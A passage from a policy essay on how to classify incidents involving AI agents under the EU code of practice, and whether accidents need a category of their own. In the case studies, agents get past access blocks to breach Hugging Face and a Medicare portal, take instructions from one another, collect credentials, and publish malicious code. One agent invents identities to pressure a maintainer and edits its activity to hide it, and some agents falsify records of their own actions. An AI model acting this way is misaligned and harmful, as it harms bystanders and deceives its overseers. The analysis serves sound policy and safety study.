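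The agents' motive is a weak argument against classifying this as loss of control, because the EU code's definition does not mention motive. The argument about shutdown is stronger, but the definition also covers losing the ability to direct a model reliably. For several days, hundreds of agents ignored the limits that OpenAI had set and took instructions from each other. One agent paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face, then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected logins and access for the group, which looks a good deal like seeking power, even if the aim was to cheat in a test. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

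The incident therefore belongs under loss of control, although the loss was temporary and OpenAI could reverse it. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, but it did not explicitly say that this was one. In 2023, the Government Office for Science described a similar scenario in which agents hijack data and computing resources to reach a goal.

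The outside investigators' figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent had a much more ordinary task. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reported that it had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use public statistics. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics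 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The agent found a security flaw there and used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, get a list of files, and write a small test file to the server. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks on the way. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The incident mainly affected Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, which took the portal offline in September and had to investigate.

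Less is known about the cause than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said it had not intended the activity, but that does not explain why an agent looking for a figure on skin creams would break into a server. The most likely explanation is the same persistence, since the agent kept looking for another way in after each refusal. OpenAI's agents also reached non-public material on other Australian government sites, including details of a database on bushfire history.

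At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that people can use agents "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon had an obvious interest in calling the incident accidental, but the word fits. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, and the agent sought access only to answer a question. It got past barriers belonging to Services Australia, not to the people supervising it. Those people could have stopped it at any time if they had been watching.

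One argument for the loss-of-control heading is that OpenAI did not document the breach until 12 August, almost two months later, and a company can hardly direct an agent whose actions it doesn't know about. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's supervision, but by the same reasoning much unsupervised work by agents would count as loss of control, including the storage agent's. The case for the heading would be stronger if the agent had hidden the break-in from OpenAI, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did.

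None of the EU's other three risks fits much better. The definition of cyber offence requires a large-scale, sophisticated attack, and Kwon called this one "not super-sophisticated". However, "lawlessness", one of the code's sources of risk, describes it closely, because the agent acted without reasonable regard for legally protected interests. A developer that tested only how well its models can hack would also have missed the problem, which was that this model hacked when its task was to look up a number.

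### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases where a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April.

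In every run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. The instructions said that the network was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the machines were in fact online. The three models involved behaved quite differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In four runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them.
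- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package, and Claude used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

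The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software in which a model runs. The company saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape the test.

Anthropic benefits from this interpretation, since customers will forgive a wrong setting more easily than a reckless model, but it also has independent support. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI on a separate test by Irregular that was also connected to the internet by mistake. The fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and OpenAI's model attacked the real site. If models from two companies make the same error under nearly the same conditions, the conditions are probably a large part of the cause.

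People ordered an attack and set no limits on where to look for the flag, so much of the destructive choice was theirs, but not all of it. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish its package, including several failed attempts to raise money for a phone number. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. Anthropic agreed that the model's behaviour fell short of ideal, whatever it believed.

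The incidents are best described as accidents involving a large degree of human error, and Opus 4.7's runs as the most clearly misaligned of them. There is little basis for calling them loss of control, because nobody tried to direct or stop a model and failed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry, classifies the events as a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. This is only weak support, because software generated the summary and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

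The EU's four risks also fit badly here. The attacks were hardly sophisticated, since they used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The malicious package is the closest match to cyber offence, because software on a public site can spread to any number of users.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the last week of July. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by running a hacking challenge on them 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

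In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. AISI warned that the numbers are small and the conditions unusual, so the rate is weak evidence about other settings.

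In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Elsewhere, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

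AISI attributed all this to the agents trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

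AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. An accident as defined here requires harm, so these are near misses, though in several cases only an attentive person prevented something worse. The agents did not break out of their sandboxes, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, which counts against classifying the incidents as loss of control. The deception counts in favour, because the EU code lists it as a possible origin of loss of control. But Mythos 5 was deceiving strangers on the internet, and a system can lie to outsiders while its operators can still switch it off. The loss-of-control heading would fit much better if the agent had hidden its actions from AISI.

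Two of the other EU risks, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, could reasonably apply. Malicious code in a widely used project could have reached many organisations, so the attack would meet the "large-scale" part of the definition of cyber offence. The rest of the definition fits only if a model can "enable" an attack that it carries out itself. Inventing people to change a maintainer's mind is plainly a "strategic distortion" of beliefs, but calling it harmful manipulation is something of a stretch when the target is one volunteer reviewing code.

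AISI avoided the old division. It wrote that harm may come from deliberate misuse and also from capable agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope". This is close to a description of accidents, though AISI's research agenda has no heading for them. The challenge measured whether agents could hack, and AISI learned how they treat bystanders only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

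### How the cases fit the lists

The table gives the most defensible place for each case. The Bletchley column refers to the declaration's disputed phrase about unintended issues of control.

| Case | Bletchley phrase | UK headings of 2023 | EU's four risks | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Fits on any reading | Loss of control | Loss of control; arguably cyber offence | Whether agents that people could still switch off were out of control |
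| Medicare portal | Fits unless the phrase means only loss of control | Neither summit heading; a "controllability issue" in the guide for developers | No clear fit | Whether getting past an outsider's barriers counts as escaping control |
| Anthropic's tests | Fits as unintended harm; partly as misalignment | Neither summit heading; closest to misapplication in Annex A | No clear fit; the malicious package is arguably cyber offence | Whether the test set-up or the models were mainly at fault |
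| AISI's test runs | Fits as misalignment, though no harm followed | Neither summit heading | Arguably cyber offence; doubtfully harmful manipulation | Whether deceiving outsiders is a sign of lost control |

All four cases involve computer intrusion or unsanctioned activity on the live internet, so they are a poor sample of accidents in general. The storage agent did not break into anything, so it would not have set off a security alarm. Anthropic found its incidents by looking specifically for internet access, so its results would not have included a model that wrecked files inside a properly sealed test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's wider collection of 44 incidents, which also includes agents that faked their results or acted against their users' intentions.

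The cases also do not show how often such things happen to ordinary customers. All four took place in training or testing, mostly with safeguards off. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Three of the four arose in tests of hacking skill, the kind of test the EU code requires for cyber offence.

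### How authorities responded

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, which was the first official complaint. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company knew only that an autonomous agent had attacked it at that point. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". If a duty to report had depended on intent, Hugging Face could not have known during those five days whether it applied.

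In Australia, the choice of category clearly affected the response, but the choice was between a software vulnerability and an AI incident, not between an accident and loss of control. On 10 September, four weeks after documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. The agency did not notice the email until the next day. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. A briefing for the minister three days later stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

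The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. When an official in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity said it had so far concentrated on the matter "from a cyber incident perspective". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI staff likewise saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported.

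That was a reasonable way to get the flaw fixed, but a poor way to find out why an agent with a harmless task had broken in, or whether it had broken in anywhere else. Part of the delay was unrelated to labels, since Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone.

After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September, the government set up a taskforce, ordered a review of its computer systems and began to consider whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government is considering requiring this for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety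 law in 2027. This is a change from July, when a commentary by UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, complained that Australia had abandoned its earlier plans and was relying on existing laws.

A duty limited to cybersecurity incidents would cover all four of these cases if it included attempts, but it would not cover the storage agent.

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the EU's AI Office and received formal questions from it. If a formal investigation follows, it could matter whether an incident counts as a loss of control, because the Commission's spokesman linked the AI Act's application during testing to that condition. On a narrow reading, the condition covers the Hugging Face breach but perhaps not Anthropic's incidents, in which no model escaped. The distinction has made no visible difference so far.

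Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, took part in the Hugging Face attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. OpenAI could also argue that the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that it never planned to release, but that argument would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reuters reported on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach earlier that month. The commission usually deals with unfair or deceptive business practices, so it has little need to decide whether an incident was an accident or a loss of control.

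The category would matter more under California's reporting law. Nobody was killed or injured, so only the provision on models that deceive their developer could apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could reply that these were small trials meant to fool an automatic scorer, and that they did not meet the law's requirement of materially increasing the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach would not qualify, because the agent did not deceive OpenAI.

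Without clear duties, much depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it. In another incident, its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German programming wiki that anyone may edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this only after independent researchers had published their findings in September. Yet these agents had done more to evade people than the one in the Medicare case. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026).

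OpenAI did not explain the delay. The episode may have seemed less urgent because there was no break-in, but that is only a guess. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. By 18 September, OpenAI was promising to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

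## Should accidents have a category of their own?

Every signatory to the EU code must assess loss of control, but it assesses accidents only if it decides they are a systemic risk. A separate category for accidents would remove that choice. Whether this would be an improvement depends partly on how much the existing categories already cover.

### Loss of control by degrees

A new category would be redundant if loss of control already includes accidents. The EU code's definition gives this objection some support because it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions two real cases that would fit this definition if it were read literally. A coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had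 only asked it to find the cheapest option. The paper also quotes an even broader definition from a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which describes the storage agent well.

Stix and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate a cost, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion. They also point out that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one wiped database does not. The second reason is better, because the scenarios show only what researchers have imagined, and someone writing about loss of control has little reason to imagine a small loss.

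They propose three grades, which the table applies to the hospital case.

| Grade | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm that is fairly easy to contain; costs below about $1.4 billion | One hospital loses its patient records |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost | Agents lock out administrators at thousands of hospitals, and it takes weeks to stop them |
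| Strict loss of control | The worst possible harm, which is permanent, such as human extinction | None |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation to $1.4 billion. They place scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and use economic cost to measure both. The score is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100 and $1.4 billion scores 62.

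A $1 million loss at one hospital scores about 41. If a faulty update causes the same loss at 2,000 hospitals, the total of $2 billion scores 63, just over the threshold. By cost alone, this accident counts as a loss of control, even though every agent stopped when it finished and any technician could have halted it sooner. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence do not always go together, and their wording requires harm that is difficult to contain. Their scheme suits disasters that are both large and hard to stop but has no clear place for a very large accident that was easy to stop.

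Under other definitions, the storage agent might not count as a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The storage agent could qualify if it affected enough hospitals. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a model must diverge from its authorised constraints until its operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes. The storage agent stayed within its permissions, so it would not qualify however many hospitals it affected. The institute also grades loss of control in its report *AI Loss of Control Risk*, and at the top level corrective measures no longer work. Many people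 working on the subject do not accept a broad definition, so a hospital cannot depend on one.

A better version of the objection is that the two problems share causes and remedies. Stix and colleagues think that "pure malfunctions", failures unrelated to misalignment, could trigger a loss of control, and that some small deviations may be early warnings of one. They recommend limiting an AI system's tools and permissions to what its task requires, and such limits would have saved the patient records. But after defining Deviation, they set it aside to focus on the two worse grades. Developers would probably set accidents aside too if accidents came under a broad loss-of-control heading.

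The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups reliability challenges and loss of control under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", so accidents can be included without counting as loss of control.

### Product safety

Another objection is that accidents belong to product safety, because the organisation using an agent knows the setting. A hospital, for example, knows which folders matter and can deny the agent permission to delete them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that deployers and developers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, that market forces will be enough in many cases, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps.

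Narayanan and Kapoor do have a category for accidents, the first of their five types of risk, but they define it differently. They call a system misaligned when it works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to express what people wanted. The storage agent would therefore be an example of everyday misalignment. They think the main defences against misalignment should also lie outside the model, so the change of label makes little difference to their argument.

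Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for market forces includes self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But they also explain why this might not happen elsewhere. Harm from a car crash is fairly easy to trace to the product, while harm from social media is much harder to attribute. The case of the hospital patient who received penicillin is closer to social media, because the doctor's prescription hides the agent's part in the injury. Cruise also had a regulator that could revoke its licence, whereas companies can sell storage agents without a licence.

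The hospital can test the agent on its own folders, but it cannot easily learn how often the underlying model misjudges unfamiliar files for other customers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of blind spots where one company's system connects to another's. They also note that many harms appear only once a model is part of an application, which supports testing by deployers. It makes sense for the developer to test the model for general carelessness and for the hospital to test the product on its own files. An accident category in the EU code would add the developer's duty without removing the hospital's.

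In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay about misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI companies for harm that malicious users cause. This objection is weaker for accidents, where the model's own behaviour is part of the cause.

### Severe and novel harm

A list of frontier risks loses much of its value if it includes everything that can go wrong with software. The AI Office has limited staff, and looking into every case of an AI deleting a folder would leave them less time for pathogens. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reserves the word "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It gives two routes to such harm: malicious actors obtaining dangerous knowledge, and an AI evading its creators'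 control.

Most known accidents with files are on a smaller scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Deletion accounts for 39% of them, including wiped drives and home directories, and 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. Losing a home directory is distressing for its owner, but it would hardly warrant alerting the AI Office.

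This is a good argument for leaving out small accidents but not large ones, because a threshold of deaths and dollars works equally well whatever the cause. The faulty update at 2,000 hospitals, for example, would cost billions. A list could set the same threshold for misuse, loss of control and accidents, and a developer that found no credible way for an accident to reach it could say so briefly.

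Supporters of a separate category must admit that their largest examples are hypothetical. Incident counts cannot establish how likely such accidents are because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, databases often depend on voluntary reports and over-represent cases that attract attention. But loss of control is on the list, even though the $30 billion cases of it in the literature are hypothetical too.

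The harm is also newer than it looks. People have always deleted the wrong folder by mistake, but now software chooses which folder to delete, after an instruction that does not mention one, and organisations trust it to do so unsupervised.

### Limits without a capability threshold

For biological weapons, a developer can ask whether its model could guide a beginner through a difficult step. There is no comparable question for accidents, since almost any agent can delete a folder. Accidents would therefore fit awkwardly among the EU code's specified risks, because the code requires capability tiers for each one.

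Loss of control is on the list even though it has a similar problem. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or at what level they become dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says it is difficult to determine when a model would be so likely to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory.

Other industries set limits on the probability of an accident. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Capability thresholds, by contrast, are only a proxy for risk. They show that a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances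 that make it likely or severe.

A very low failure rate is hard to prove by testing alone. To be 95% confident that an agent fails no more than once in a billion runs, a developer would need about three billion runs without a failure. Combining safeguards is more practical. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes patient records once in 10,000 clean-ups, and the hospital's backup fails once in 1,000 attempts to restore them. If the two failures are independent, the hospital permanently loses its records once in 10 million clean-ups. If 2,000 hospitals each run one clean-up a week, there would be about one permanent loss every 96 years among them, compared with about ten a year without backups.

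In the original case, the agent also deleted the backup, so the failures were not independent. A limit on failure rates therefore works best alongside a limit on what the agent can reach, which is largely up to the hospital.

### What the current tests miss

The main argument for a separate category is that a developer can run every test for the four specified risks without learning how its model handles a customer's files.

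Researchers have started to test whether AI agents cause harm that nobody asked for. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses harmless instructions to draw out harmful behaviour from agents that operate computers. Evaluators judge whether a risky action, such as deleting or sending data, was dangerous, unnecessary or excessive for the task. They also check whether the instruction itself called for the harm, in which case the agent was only obeying. A test designed to provoke failures shows that they can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen in ordinary use.

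Companies can run such tests voluntarily, but a bad result would not require them to hold back a model. No test will give a perfect estimate, either. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated, and an agent may be less careful when it thinks its actions have no real consequences, as some of Anthropic's models were in 2026.

### Copies and approvals

Technicians make mistakes too, but 2,000 technicians rarely make the same one in the same week. If each independently deletes patient records once in 10,000 weekly clean-ups, the chance of two or more hospitals losing their records in any given week is below 2%. If 2,000 agents instead share a flaw that appears in one week out of 10,000 and affects all of them, the average number of losses is the same, but they all happen at once and no neighbouring hospital can help.

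Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, but they regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident and recommend decentralisation. Decentralisation would help if hospitals used agents built on different models, but much less if they bought twenty products that all ran on the same one.

Every copy of a model failing at once is an extreme case, since hospitals organise their folders differently and give different instructions. Ordinary software can also fail everywhere after a bad update, and companies already reduce that risk by releasing updates in stages. The risk of copies failing together is therefore a better reason to make the model's developer responsible for accidents than to give accidents a separate category.

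Agents also increasingly act without anyone reviewing each step. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report warns that this makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Requiring approval for every action would do little to solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people either to approve everything automatically or to lose business to less careful competitors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* adds that users cannot reliably recognise what an agent's commands will do to their files. The hospital's technician might have approved the deletion without realising what was in the folder.

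A better remedy is to make actions reversible. The storage agent could move files to a holding area for 30 days before deleting them, and a circuit breaker could stop it if it tried to move thousands of patient records. The hospital or the agent's supplier could add both features without changing the EU code. But the holding area would take up the space the technician wanted to free, so the hospital would be tempted to shorten the 30 days. Some harm, such as a leaked password, also can't be reversed.

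### Choosing the lighter duty

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions in a classification scheme to reduce their regulatory burden. The EU code makes this possible, because a developer avoids most of the work of assessing destructive agents if it decides that they are neither a loss of control nor a separate systemic risk.

A separate category would not automatically solve this problem, because it would create a new boundary between accidents and loss of control. If accidents carried lighter duties, a company whose agents had ignored its restrictions would have a reason to call the result an accident. The categories should therefore be allowed to overlap and should carry similar duties. A developer unsure where a case belonged would then assess it under both and gain little by arguing about the label.

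### Three possible amendments

The EU could deal with accidents by adding a fifth specified risk, widening the definition of loss of control, or requiring a particular kind of test.

A fifth specified risk could cover large-scale harm from actions that go beyond what users and developers intended. Every signatory would then have to write scenarios of such harm, test for it and decide in advance how much risk to accept. The drafters would need to set a minimum severity, to exclude minor accidents such as a lost file, and allow failure rates in place of capability tiers. The AI Act also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the drafters would have to settle the dispute over whether it is.

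The main drawback would be that every model the safety chapter covers would need a full assessment, normally with outside evaluators, even if few customers used the model as an agent. The AI Office would also have to review the results with its existing staff. This is a lot to ask on the basis of accidents that have mostly been small so far.

**A wider definition of loss of control** would be easier to draft. The EU could add that people lose control when they can no longer reliably keep a model's actions within intended limits. Developers already have to assess loss of control, so they could extend their scenarios and tests. The code could also adopt grades like those of Stix and colleagues, with failure rates for minor deviations and emergency plans for agents that people cannot easily stop.

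The main drawback of a wider definition would be a less useful warning. Officials who received a report of "loss of control" would not know whether an agent had deleted a folder or was copying itself across the internet. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and a wider definition would make such thresholds harder to agree on. Stix and colleagues worry that the term could lead people to raise false alarms. Developers might also continue to test only for escape, since escape would still be part of the definition, unless the code required separate tests for each grade.

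**Mandatory tests for unintended destructive actions** would not require a new category. Before releasing a model that can act through software tools, a developer would give it thousands of harmless tasks on realistic copies of computer systems, where it can actually delete and change things. The developer would then report to the AI Office how often the model did damage that the task did not call for. The code would also need to require, at a minimum, that the developer set an acceptable rate in advance and fix or restrict any model that exceeds it.

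Such tests need a working definition of "unintended", and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, provides one. An outcome counts as unintended if it meets four conditions:

- The instruction did not explicitly ask for it.
- A careful, competent agent could have completed the task without it.
- It violates a normal expectation about the setting or about safety.
- It results from a plausible misunderstanding, an instruction applied too broadly, or excessive use of delegated control.

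The deletion of the patient records meets all four conditions. The technician asked only for disk space, a careful agent could have looked for old log files first, and hospitals expect to keep their records. If the technician had explicitly told the agent to delete the patient records, the deletion would not count, even if the hospital regretted it. An instruction to delete everything older than five years is harder to classify, because it covers the records without naming them. The test designers would have to decide such cases in advance.

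The main burden would be building realistic tests and keeping them up to date. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in instructions or set-up can alter evaluation results, and that testers may give a model less effective tools than its later users will. Developers would need a common protocol, because otherwise each could choose the set-up in which its model did best. The tests would also have to measure useful work, because an agent that asked permission before every action would have an excellent safety score, but a busy technician would soon approve its requests without reading them.

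This is the best of the three amendments to try first. It would make developers look for careless behaviour before anyone had to agree on whether accidents are a systemic risk, and the results would help settle that question. When the EU's drafters drew up the code's mandatory list, they considered, among other things, whether existing work had shown that a risk could be assessed. A few years of test results could show that accidents can be assessed, or that they are too rare or too minor to need a place on the list.
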